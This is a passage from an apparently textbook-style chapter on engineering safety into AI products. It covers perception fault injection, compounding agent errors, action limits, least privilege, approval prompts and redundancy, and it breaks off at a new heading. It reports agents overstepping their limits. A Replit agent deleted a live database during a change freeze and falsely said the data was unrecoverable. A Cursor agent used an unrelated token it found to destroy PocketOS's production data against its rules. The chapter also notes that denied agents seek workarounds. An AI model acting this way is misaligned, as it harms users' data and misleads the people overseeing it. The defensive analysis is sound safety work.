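Both driving systems are now long out of date. More recently, in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025) altered the information that perception passes to the car's controller. This let them test how the controller responds to an error without assuming which sensor or model caused it. The simulated car had to cross a one-way street with no traffic lights while five vehicles with right of way approached. They ran 8,695 clean simulations and 9,661 with one of six kinds of false perception.

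Missed vehicles, blind regions, rotated positions, and delays of about 0.3 or 0.6 seconds significantly raised the odds of a collision. Phantom vehicles did too, although a designer might expect false alarms only to make a car more cautious. Misjudging every vehicle's distance from the junction by the same random proportion reduced the gap to other traffic but did not significantly raise the odds of a collision. These results come from one junction and one controller, and the baseline perception came from the simulator's own record of the scene, so it lacked the ordinary errors of a real car's perception.

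### Why most perception errors change nothing

*Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that standard detection scores treat all errors equally, and proposes scoring each error by the effort a car would need to avoid the resulting collision. Another approach is to run the planner on two versions of a scene and see whether its decision changes.

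*Check Your Blind Spots* (Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compares decisions made from coarse and sharp versions of real camera images, 320 and 960 pixels along the longer side. A braking controller chose between carrying on, slowing down and braking hard. Although the detector missed objects in the coarse images, the controller chose the same action as with the sharp ones in 79% to 93% of frames, depending on the dataset. In a separate test of 12,146 scenes, a planner's path from the coarse images was within half a metre of its path from the sharp ones 91% of the time.

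The braking rule explains why so many errors have no effect. The controller calculates how hard the car must brake to stop before each object in its path, and acts on the highest figure. For a stationary object, the required deceleration is the speed squared divided by twice the distance. At 15 m/s, a stopped car 30 metres ahead requires 225 ÷ 60 = 3.75 m/s², which is above the controller's threshold of 3.5 m/s² for hard braking. Failing to detect that car could be fatal, unless another object already requires hard braking. The controller considers only objects within 1.2 metres of the centre of the car's path, so failing to detect a car parked 3 metres to the side changes nothing.

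Pham Cong and colleagues used this to choose which areas a car should examine more closely. Their software places imaginary objects around the car and notes where one would change the controller's action. It then re-examines those areas in sharper detail, along with the detected objects that led to the current action. This raised agreement with the actions chosen from the full sharp image to between 97.5% and 98.7% of frames, using about a quarter of the pixels. It corrected 87% to 92% of the disagreements, compared with 20% to 29% from examining the same number of pixels in random places. Test engineers could use the same kind of map to decide where missed objects deserve the most attention.

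However, an action that matches the one chosen from the sharp images can still be wrong. Even with the full sharp images, the controller missed between 18% and 48% of the episodes that required braking according to human labels.

### How errors add up in software agents

A car gets fresh sensor data several times a second, but a software agent often builds each step on the result of the last. Suppose an agent needs 100 steps to finish a task, gets each one right 99% of the time, and fails if it makes any error. Its chance of success is 0.99^100, or about 37%. A check that catches and corrects 90% of errors lowers the error rate from 1% to 0.1% per step, which raises the chance of success to 0.999^100, or about 90%.

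*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula to calculate how long a task an agent can complete. If each step has accuracy p, the chance of success falls to s after ln(s) ÷ ln(p) steps. An agent has an even chance of completing 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step, and 693 steps at 99.9%.

These calculations assume that errors are independent and occur at a constant rate, and that the agent never recovers from one. Real agents can do better than the formula predicts because they sometimes correct their mistakes, and some mistakes do not affect the result. Errors may also cluster in a few difficult tasks. If the agent makes no errors in nine tasks out of ten and gets 10% of steps wrong in the tenth, its average accuracy is still 99% per step, but it completes about 90% of tasks.

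Agents can also do worse, because one error can cause another. *A Threshold Model of Fault Propagation in AI-Native Software Ecosystems* (2026) gives a hypothetical example from billing software. A code change wrongly leaves out the last day of each billing period, and passes review because its tests use only dates in the middle of a month. A second change builds on the first and counts 30 days in March. A third could then use that number to calculate customers' charges. The check in the earlier calculation may also catch fewer than nine errors in ten if it uses the same model as the agent and misses the same kinds of errors.

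### When a model sees its own mistakes

Sinha and colleagues tested whether the error rate stays constant. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even for the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, the chance of an error-free run fell below 50% within 15 turns. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would have stayed above 50% until turn 69.

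To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with histories containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was on turn 100. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect on that turn when the history was correct, but they also got worse as the share of errors rose. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not get worse, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

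Telling models to recheck their earlier totals did not reliably help. Showing them only the most recent turns helped, but this is practical only when the agent does not need the older information. The researchers also read annotated records of failed runs on three more realistic benchmarks and, from their own reading, judged that roughly 20% to 48% of failures resembled this pattern.

Reasoning models also have a much lower basic error rate. When Sinha and colleagues asked for the whole sum in a single turn, GPT-5 handled 2,176 steps with at least 80% accuracy. By the formula, that means about 99.99% accuracy per step. But adding numbers from a list is far simpler than most office work, so this result is weak evidence of how long an agent can work safely with real files and customers.

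An error may travel some way before anyone can see it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traces 95 failed runs from the original error to the first symptom and finds a median of five hops between them. In one common route, the error began as a false belief, one agent sent it to another, and an agent then acted on it. In 90% of the failed runs of one system, Magentic-One, the record contained evidence against the error, but the agents had not used it. The study covers only failures, so it cannot show how often agents recover.

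### Errors that pass between agents

Some products divide a task among several agents in the hope that they will correct one another. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team across 260 combinations of model, layout and benchmark, giving each the same tools and a matched computing budget. The failure ratios below are calculated from the average completion rates.

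| Layout | How the agents work | Tasks completed | Failures relative to one agent | Trace-level amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | One agent does everything | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent | Agents work apart and a final step joins their answers | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Centralised | A coordinator divides and checks the work | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Decentralised | Agents debate with one another | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
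| Hybrid | A coordinator, plus direct messages between agents | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

The figure of 17.2 is an estimate, taken from records of the runs, of the extra work that coordination failures cause, not a ratio of failure rates. Independent teams cannot fail 17 times as often as a single agent, because a single agent already fails 53% of the time. Kim and colleagues put the actual ratio of failure rates at about 1.1 to 1.3. They also found that amplification did not significantly predict performance after they controlled for other features of the teams.

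The type of task mattered more. Centralised teams did 81% better than a single agent on financial analysis, where agents could research different questions in parallel. On a planning task in which each step depended on the last, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent.

A coordinator can greatly reduce failures if it catches errors. Suppose four agents each have a 5% chance of error and any one error spoils the result. Without checks, the team fails 18.5% of the time (1 − 0.95⁴). If a coordinator catches and corrects nine errors in ten, the failure rate falls to 2%.

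Agents that share messages can also pass errors to one another. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted one false claim in a group of agents and counted how many came to rely on it. In their fitted model, the final share was 100% in groups with a central agent, 98% in groups where agents messaged one another freely, and 82% to 92% in layered groups. Central coordination therefore offers little protection if the coordinator accepts the error.

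Their model resembles one for an infectious disease. Early on, an error spreads if β × ρ is greater than δ, where β is the chance that one agent's message convinces another, ρ measures how densely the agents are connected, and δ is the chance that an agent drops the error in a given round. If each of six agents reads messages from all the others, ρ is 5. With the fitted values for a decentralised group, β × ρ is 0.37 × 5 = 1.85, while δ is 0.025. Agents almost never dropped the error, so adding checks is likely to help more than removing a few connections. Xie and colleagues built a check that traces each claim back through the messages, and it kept the error out of the final result in at least 89% of runs.

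A broken agent does not always lower its group's performance. In *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026), agents post findings to a shared store and work without waiting for one another. Seven healthy agents scored 19.4% on a research benchmark, both on their own and with an eighth that failed at every step. But the eighth agent returned only error messages and posted nothing, so the others had no false claims from it to use. A confident wrong answer is harder to contain because other agents can mistake it for a valid finding.

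### What injected faults cannot show

Fault injection measures what happens after an error, but not how often the error occurs. If a dangerous outcome follows 3% of missed pedestrians, the risk still depends on whether the car misses one a day or one a year. The error rate has to come from records of the product in use.

Even if 5,000 representative trials produce no hazard, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 5,000 at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a fleet that encountered the same fault 100,000 times a year would average 60 hazards a year.

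Engineers can inject only the faults they think of, and only into scenarios they have built. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) warns that systems in open surroundings will meet new kinds of objects even within the conditions their designers planned for. It also notes that machine-learned parts trained on simulated data can perform worse on real data. Tests that rely on simulated images may be misleading for the same reason. Records of ordinary use can help with both problems. Uber's drives, for example, could have supplied realistic scenarios of people crossing outside crosswalks and an estimate of how often this happened.

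## Limiting what a mistaken command can do

Tests can't cover every error, so a product also needs protection that works whichever error occurs. The easiest way to provide it is to limit the AI's power to do harm. If a voice assistant can't unlock the front door, a misheard word can't make it let a burglar in, and the team can rely on that without knowing how often the assistant mishears.

### Five ways to limit an action

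A designer can limit an action in five ways, several of which appear in *Planning for Mistakes*, another chapter of the Carnegie Mellon textbook:

- Remove it. A smart speaker in a child's bedroom does not need to place orders.
- Cap its size. WHYY's *Amazon Echo recorded and sent couple's conversation* (2018) recalls an Echo that ordered a $170 dollhouse for a six-year-old who had asked for one. A $50 limit on spoken orders would have prevented this. The cap should also cover the day's total, since 100 orders of $49 come to $4,900.
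- Make it reversible. In 2016 a radio story about the Echo included a spoken command to set the temperature to 70 degrees, and a listener's thermostat obeyed. It did little harm because the listener could turn it back.
- Delay it. An hour's wait before an order ships gives the buyer time to cancel, provided that the product tells the buyer about the order.
- Require confirmation. The assistant asks before it acts.

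Removing or capping an action works even if nobody is paying attention. An undo button requires someone to notice the mistake afterwards, a delay requires someone to notice before time runs out, and a confirmation requires attention at the moment of the request. A designer should therefore consider these safeguards in that order, starting with removal or a cap, and move down the list only as far as the product's purpose requires. How far to go depends mainly on how bad the harm could be and whether anyone could reverse it.

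| | Someone can fully undo it | Nobody can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Minor harm | Act at once, report the action and offer an undo | Cap the size and the daily total |
| Serious harm | Delay it for longer than people usually take to notice | Remove it, or require confirmation on a separate channel |

A product should act immediately when waiting would be dangerous, as with a call to the emergency services. Designers also need to judge whether an action is reversible by its effect on people. For example, deleting a voice message from a server does not make someone who has heard it forget its contents.

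### The recording in Portland

In May 2018 the Seattle television station KIRO 7 reported that an Echo near Portland, Oregon, had recorded a couple's private conversation and sent it to one of their contacts. The couple had Amazon devices in every room to control the heating, lights and security system. The recipient, who was in Seattle and worked for the husband, phoned and told them to unplug the devices. They believed him when he said they had been talking about hardwood floors.

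Pullen (2018), in *Amazon Explains Why Woman's Amazon Alexa Device Randomly Recorded and Shared Her Conversation*, gives the company's account of what happened:

1. The Echo mistook a word in the conversation for "Alexa" and woke up.
2. It interpreted the talk that followed as a request to send a message.
3. It asked aloud "To whom?" and matched the background talk to a name in the contact list.
4. It asked aloud whether that name was right, and interpreted more background talk as "right".

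Amazon called this string of events unlikely, but unlikely chains do occur in a product with so many users. Suppose a speaker wakes by mistake once a day, and each of the three later mishearings then has a one-in-100 chance. The whole chain would have a one-in-a-million chance per speaker per day, or about 100 unwanted messages a day across 100 million speakers. The true chances must have been far lower, since Amazon described the event as extremely rare. But WHYY mentions a North Carolina man who had reported the same thing a year earlier, when his Echo sent 20 seconds of conversation to his insurance agent.

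The wife, Danielle, said that the device gave no audible warning before it sent the recording, which conflicts with Amazon's account that it asked two questions aloud. On either account, the couple did not knowingly answer a question. The confirmation failed because it relied on the same faulty speech recognition that had caused the problem. The couple kept talking, so each question was followed by speech that the software could mistake for a name or the word "right".

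Amazon offered to switch off messaging and calls on Danielle's devices so that she could keep the smart-home features. A mistaken command could then not have sent a message, and someone who never sends messages by voice would not have missed the feature.

### How often speakers woke by mistake

The best measurements of false waking come from *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?* (Schönherr, Golla and colleagues, 2020). The researchers placed 11 smart speakers about a metre from a loudspeaker in a soundproof room and attached a light sensor to each speaker's indicator. They played each 24-hour sample of television, news and recorded speech twice. They then replayed every suspected trigger ten times and discarded any in which someone had said the wake word or a related one.

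Thirteen days' worth of English audio produced 100 false triggers for "Alexa", 80 for "Computer", 9 for "Hey Siri" and 198 for Microsoft's Cortana. Typical causes were similar-sounding phrases, such as "a lesson" for "Alexa" and "a city" for "Hey Siri". About three quarters of the false triggers on the Amazon and Google speakers recurred in at least four of the ten replays, so listening to the same sound a second time would often repeat the mistake.

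The manufacturers had added a second check, in which a more powerful recogniser in the cloud examined the same audio. It also accepted about half of the false triggers, depending on the wake word. Microsoft's let through only 8 of 197, so a second check on the same sound can work if it is strict enough. The cloud check also limited how much sound the Echo uploaded, which was usually one or two seconds when the check rejected a trigger, compared with ten seconds or more when it accepted one.

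The Echo that the researchers took apart scored each sound from 0 to 1 and woke when the score was above 0.57, or above 0.43 while it was playing music or in a call. A lower threshold makes the speaker easier to use in a noisy room, and waking by mistake is harmless if the speaker then only plays a song. The product could still require much more certainty before sending a message.

### Confirming on a separate channel

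Having the owner confirm a message by tapping their phone avoids relying on the microphone. Suppose 1,000 unwanted messages reach the confirmation step. If the assistant mishears background talk as "right" one time in ten, it sends 100 of them. If it instead shows the recipient's name on the phone and waits for a tap, and people tap by mistake one time in 500, it sends two. The assistant also sends nothing if nobody responds to the phone prompt.

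Requiring a tap on a phone to confirm each message means that every sender needs a phone and a free hand. This defeats the purpose of a voice assistant for someone who is cooking, and may shut out people who cannot use their hands. A reasonable compromise is to accept spoken confirmation for something like a shopping list and require the tap only for actions that nobody can undo, such as sending a recording or a payment. People who cannot use a phone could confirm those actions through another separate channel, such as a large button or switch.

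### When people act on a wrong answer

An assistant can also cause harm by giving advice that a person then acts on. In *Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants for Medical Information* (2018), Bickmore, Trinh and colleagues gave 54 people medical problems to solve by asking Siri, Alexa or Google Assistant in their own words. Each participant then described what they would do, and a physician and a pharmacist rated the worst harm that could follow.

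Participants chose an action in only 168 of 394 tasks. Of those actions, 49 could have caused some harm and 27 could have caused death. The widely quoted figures of 29% and 16% are shares of these completed tasks, so they do not measure how many users would come to harm. Bickmore and colleagues also wrote the problems to be difficult, with several facts to consider at once.

| Assistant | Tasks | Tasks where the person chose an action | Potentially harmful actions | Harmful share of all tasks | Harmful share of chosen actions |
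|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexa | 136 | 11 | 2 | 1% | 18% |
| Google Assistant | 129 | 57 | 20 | 16% | 35% |
| Siri | 129 | 100 | 27 | 21% | 27% |

Alexa had by far the smallest share of tasks that led to potentially harmful actions, mainly because it seldom gave a usable answer. People acted on its answers in only 11 cases, too few to tell whether those actions were less often harmful than actions based on the other assistants' answers. Participants were least satisfied with Alexa and most inclined to follow Siri, the assistant that led to the most potentially harmful actions.

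In one case, a participant told Siri about taking OxyContin, an opioid painkiller, for back pain and asked how many drinks were allowed that night. Siri mistakenly set an alarm for 10 p.m. The participant concluded that it was safe to drink until ten, which could have been fatal. Limiting what Siri could do would not have helped, because setting an alarm is normally harmless and easy to reverse, and the danger came from how the participant interpreted it.

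The error rates in these studies do not carry over to current assistants, because Amazon and Google have since rebuilt theirs on large language models, as Alexa+ and Gemini for Home. A language model is likely to handle a question about opioids and alcohol far better than the Siri of 2018. But if the assistant mishears the user, the model still starts from the wrong request, and Zhou and colleagues' office agents made harmful bookings even after they had read about the danger. The case for limits therefore remains, though designers need new measurements to decide how strict they should be.

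### Checks on spoken advice

A product can screen an answer by its topic, its source and who is listening. Screening by source alone would not have prevented the penny challenge, because it came from a responsible source. A topic check that stopped instructions involving mains electricity would have blocked it, as would a rule that children who ask for a challenge get one from a list people have reviewed.

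The assistant can apply the last rule only if it can identify the speaker as a child. Assistants can recognise a voice with a stored profile, but Schönherr and colleagues note that they can mistake a similar voice or a recording for it, and that manufacturers treat unknown voices as guests. The safer default is to give unknown voices the answers meant for a child, although adult visitors will sometimes find the assistant overcautious.

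Every check of this kind also blocks some harmless requests. Suppose people ask for 10,000 activities and 20 of the answers would be dangerous. A check that catches 90% of the dangerous answers and wrongly blocks 2% of the others stops 18 dangerous answers and about 200 harmless ones, or about 11 harmless answers for each dangerous one. That ratio is acceptable if the check prevents electrocution, but not if it only prevents a dull party game. Offering a reviewed alternative instead of a refusal makes wrongly blocked answers matter less, because the child still gets a challenge.

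Warnings are a weaker measure. In *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants* (Bickmore, Ólafsson and O'Leary, 2021), 32 people put medical questions to simulated assistants that always gave harmful advice. After half of the 128 answers, the assistant added that its information did not replace a doctor's advice. Participants said they would contact a health professional in 19 of the 64 cases with this warning and 4 of the 64 without it. Several said they would stop taking the warning seriously if they heard it every time.

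The researchers also varied whether the assistant repeated the question back correctly. When it did, participants chose to follow the harmful advice in 33 of 64 cases, compared with 21 of 64 when it garbled the question. Repeating a request back is a good way to catch mishearing, but it can also make people trust a bad answer, because they take proof that the assistant heard them correctly as a sign that its answer is right.

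### Software agents and deleted databases

The same limits apply to software agents, which can do far more damage than a speaker in a few seconds. In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing an agent from Replit, a platform for building software by describing it. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes, but this was only an instruction, and the agent could still change the database. The agent also wrongly told him that he could not restore the data, which he then recovered himself.

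Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that deleting live data from a development environment "should never be possible". The company began automatically separating test databases from live ones, improved its tools for restoring data, and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. These changes limit what the agent can do or the damage it can cause, without requiring the model to follow instructions more reliably.

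The next spring a similar accident happened to PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, describes how an agent in the code editor Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, ran into a problem with a login credential during a routine job in a test environment on 24 April 2026. The agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. To do this it needed a token, a digital key that lets software give commands to Railway, and it found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token only to manage web addresses, but it worked for every command on the account.

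The deletion took nine seconds and erased both the live database and the backups that Railway kept in the same volume. The most recent copy that PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived at rental counters to collect cars, and the businesses had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway recovered the data by 27 April, according to Tom's Hardware (2026).

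Railway's own account, Mahmoud Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, largely confirms this. A person who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a program that gave the same command deleted the volume at once. The company had reason to know this was dangerous. Another customer had lost a volume on 13 April, and in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) an employee explained that the 48-hour window covered only deletions made through the website. Railway (2026) has since extended the window to commands from programs.

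The change would have saved PocketOS, which noticed the loss within minutes. It might not save a company that loses data at 5 p.m. on a Friday and doesn't check until 9 a.m. on Monday, 64 hours later. A delay should be longer than the longest period when nobody is likely to check, or the provider should send an alert that reaches someone over the weekend.

Similar accidents have continued with newer models. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reports that an agent running Claude Opus 5 confused a live database with a test one, and that backups restored only part of the data. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*, describes an October incident in which an agent reportedly deleted the finished edit of a Swedish reality show's coming season. These reports do not show how often agents cause such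 damage, but they suggest that better models still need limits.

### Least privilege and denial by default

Computer security has had rules for this problem for half a century. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) wrote that every program should have only the privileges it needs for its job, which engineers call the principle of least privilege, and that a system should deny access unless someone has explicitly granted it. They reasoned that if a designer forgets to grant a permission, a legitimate user is refused and complains, so the mistake is soon found, whereas nobody may notice a forgotten prohibition until the damage is done.

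PocketOS's token broke both rules. Crane complained that Railway's tokens were all effectively unlimited. Abdelwahab replied that some were restricted to one workspace or project, but admitted that the easiest way to create a token on the website gave it more access than the work required. Both are partly right, because the restricted tokens limit where a program can act, but Abdelwahab does not describe one that limits which commands it can give. A token for managing web addresses should not allow a program to delete anything, wherever it is used.

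For a team that gives an agent access to real systems, the rules lead to four practical measures:

- Give the agent its own credentials, limited to the commands and data that the task needs, and keep all others off the machine where it runs. Credentials that expire quickly do less harm if one is left behind.
- Let it work on a test copy, with credentials that do not open the live system. A label saying "test" is not enough.
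- Keep backups in a separate place, under an account that the agent cannot use, and practise restoring them.
- Have the agent propose changes that take effect only when a person applies them. Railway's website collects changes in this way and shows them for review. This protects nothing if the agent's credentials also allow it to apply them.

These measures take time. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes, closed environments that stop an agent from reaching anything outside, as safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new ability. This work is greatest at the start. A developer in a hurry can also reasonably object that a sandboxed agent cannot fix the real system. Most tasks do not involve deleting live data, though, and for the few that do, a person can grant the agent that power and withdraw it afterwards.

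Written instructions are no substitute for limits on what a command can do. Crane's project rules and Cursor's own rules prohibited the agent from running destructive commands without a request. Afterwards, the agent listed the rules it had broken. Such a list is poor evidence of why a model acted as it did, but it shows that the rules were available to the model and did not stop it.

### Whether people read what they approve

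Many products instead ask a person to approve each risky step. Crane wanted Railway to make users type a volume's name before deleting it, or approve the deletion by text message or email. Typing the name would not have helped much, because an agent that can send the command can also type the name. As in Portland, the confirmation has to come through a channel that the source of the error cannot use. Email does not meet this requirement if the agent can read the owner's email and approve its own request.

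Even a separate channel fails if the person approves requests without reading them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. This figure is weak evidence on its own that users don't read the prompts, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of them if one in 100 were dangerous.

Anthropic's test, which used commands known to be dangerous, provides better evidence. According to its figures, reported by the blog Hyrax, people stopped only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). They stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic check stopped 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic had an interest in this result because it was defending a decision to ask users less often, but independent work is consistent with it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your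 Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of these, the user had let actions run without prompts, often to avoid answering hundreds per session.

The objection that frequent confirmations train people to click "yes" is therefore largely right. It is a reason to request confirmation rarely, and not to rely on the answer when data is at stake. If a product makes most actions reversible, it can carry them out immediately and request confirmation only for the rest. But the testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands even early in a session, so reducing the number of prompts will not solve the problem alone.

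A prompt should also give the user enough information to decide, and in 31 of the 290 reports it did not. It typically showed the command but not its effect, and even a short command can run a script that does almost anything. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that prompts should show whether an action can be undone, with stronger warnings when it cannot. A tired person has a better chance of deciding well when the prompt reads "Delete the live customer database; no backup exists" than when it shows a line of code. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) takes a similar approach for people without a software background, with rules about spending, sending, deleting and access to private information.

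Another option is to ask the user to approve the whole plan once, and *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes several products that do this. Hyrax reports that users reject 39% of plans but only about 3% of individual prompts. People probably read plans more carefully, but they may also reject a plan because they dislike the approach, so the figure does not measure how many dangers they catch. An approved plan can also go wrong when the agent meets an unexpected problem, as it would have at PocketOS, where the agent responded to one by deleting a volume.

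*Let the Agent Do It?* notes that when a user denies permission, agents look for another way to do the task. This is useful when the user objects only to the method, such as reading a private file, but dangerous when the user objects to the result. If a user refuses a deletion, the product should therefore block every command and credential the agent could use to carry it out.

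## Adding backups that do not fail together

Limits suit actions that a product can do without, such as placing orders or deleting files. A self-driving car needs its brakes and its view of the road, so its designers protect those functions with redundancy, fitting more than one part that can do each job.

### What a second part is worth

Suppose a car has two braking units, either of which can stop it, and each fails once in 1,000 demands. If their failures are independent, both fail on the same demand once in a million times (1,000 × 1,000). Adding a second unit is usually much easier than making one unit a thousand times more reliable.

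However, real parts are seldom fully independent. In a common-cause failure, supposedly independent parts fail for the same reason. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, give the example of two pressure sensors that miss a dangerous rise because solids have plugged their shared pipe connection. They advise looking for anything the parts have in common, such as design, software, location, procedures or maintenance staff. For an AI product, the list should also include training data and, for a fleet of vehicles, any cloud service the vehicles share.

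Engineers usually estimate the effect with the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. Beta (β) is the share of a part's failures that come from a shared cause. If each part fails with probability q, the probability that both fail is about:

P = βq + ((1 − β)q)²

The term βq covers shared failures, which disable both parts at once, and the squared term covers separate failures that happen to coincide. If q is 0.001 and 5% of failures are shared:

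- Shared failures: 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005
- Coinciding separate failures: (0.95 × 0.001)² = 0.0000009
- Total: 0.0000509, or about 5 in 100,000

The pair's failure rate is therefore about 50 times the simple estimate, and 98% of its failures are shared. Adding a third identical unit would cut the chance of separate failures coinciding to less than one in a billion, but it would not reduce shared failures, so the system would still fail about 5 times in 100,000. Halving β would halve the total, so designers of a product that already has two units usually gain more by separating them than by adding a third.

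The right value of β is often uncertain. The checklist in IEC 61508, an international safety standard, gives 0.5% to 5% for the computers that make decisions and 1% to 10% for sensors and for devices such as valves, though Rausand and Lundteigen note that its scores seem somewhat arbitrary. In records from US nuclear plants, about 1.07% of failure events among motor-driven pumps disabled two at once (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*). For a pair of pumps, this means about 2.1% of each pump's failures are shared, because each double event counts as a failure of both. The share of double events rose to about 3.5% when the cause was environmental, such as debris or heat.

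Giving a part and its backup different designs doesn't help much if the same technician services both incorrectly. *Towards An Improved β-factor Estimation for Safety-Critical Railway Systems* (Govardhan Rao, 2026) found that most common-cause failures in railway data came from operational factors, whereas the standard's checklist concentrates on design.

### What happens when the parts disagree

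In a hot standby, a second part runs continuously so that it can take over as soon as the first fails. This works well if the first part stops responding. If the first part instead produces a plausible wrong output, comparing the two parts' outputs shows only that one of them is wrong.

Some systems only need to detect that two programs disagree. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes two such systems. On the Airbus A310, two different programs controlled the wing flaps and slats, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed too much, because the crew could land safely without it. Swedish State Railways also used two programs to control signals around Gothenburg, and the signals turned red if the programs disagreed.

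A system that has to keep working can use three parts and follow any two that agree, which engineers call two-out-of-three voting. Voting also balances missed dangers against false alarms. Suppose a detector misses one danger in 1,000 and raises a false alarm in one safe situation in 1,000. With independent errors, the possible rules compare as follows:

| Rule for braking | Misses per million dangers | False alarms per million safe situations |
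|---|---|---|
| One detector | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Two detectors, either is enough | 1 | 2,000 |
| Two detectors, both must agree | 2,000 | 1 |
| Three detectors, two must agree | 3 | 3 |

Two detectors can nearly eliminate either kind of error, but only by doubling the other. Three detectors that vote can greatly reduce both. However, if 5% of misses are shared, the misses in the last row rise from 3 to about 53 per million, because a vote can't correct an error that most of the detectors make.

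### The Boeing 737 MAX

A backup protects a system only if the system uses it. The Boeing 737 MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the wing meets the air. A program called MCAS pushed the nose down when this angle seemed too high, but it read only one of the sensors on any given flight.

On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down, the pilots raised it, and the cycle repeated more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the sea. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed the following March after MCAS again acted on a false reading from one sensor. The two crashes killed 346 people.

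In civil aviation, no single fault is supposed to be able to cause a catastrophe. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) attributes the Boeing 737 MAX crashes to requirements that did not address the likelihood and hazards of one faulty sensor. As with the Mars Polar Lander, the software could meet its specification and still destroy the craft.

Boeing's revised software compares the two sensors and keeps MCAS off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees, so the 21-degree error would not have triggered MCAS. The comparison can't identify the faulty sensor, but it doesn't need to, because pilots can fly the aircraft without MCAS. Boeing also stopped MCAS from repeating its command during a single event, which limits the damage if both sensors are wrong together.

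### Copies and different designs

Identical copies protect against random hardware faults, such as a worn-out chip, because two chips seldom wear out at the same moment. They don't protect against design faults, which every copy shares. Two copies of Uber's prediction software would have discarded the pedestrian's tracking history at the same time. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* makes this distinction and notes that the success of redundant hardware does not automatically carry over to software.

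The usual answer is design diversity, in which separate teams build different versions from the same specification and the system follows the majority. Knight and Leveson tested whether such versions fail independently. They had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass 200 test cases before the researchers ran it on a million random ones and compared its results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

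The programs were reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.0007. If each program had failed independently at its own rate, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million cases. They did so on 1,255, about ten times as many. The gap was 100 standard deviations, so Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis that the failures were independent. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

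Shared faults appeared in programs from both universities. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the same case. Different people tend to make the same mistakes on the difficult parts of a problem.

Algirdas Avižienis, a pioneer of the method, and several of his former students objected that the experiment had tested a casual classroom process and that a rigorous one would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that they could find no evidence that the critics had tested independence in their own experiments, and that a NASA-led study using a method close to the critics' own had also rejected the assumption of independence.

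But Knight and Leveson's own data support the critics' broader point that diversity can still help. Groups of three voting programs failed at a rate of 0.00004, about 17 times less often than single programs. That is a large improvement, but independent failures would have given a much lower rate, roughly 0.000001 based on the published failure rates. Proving that any particular pair of programs is independent enough is also hard. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't establish independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical systems require.

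### How often AI models make the same mistake

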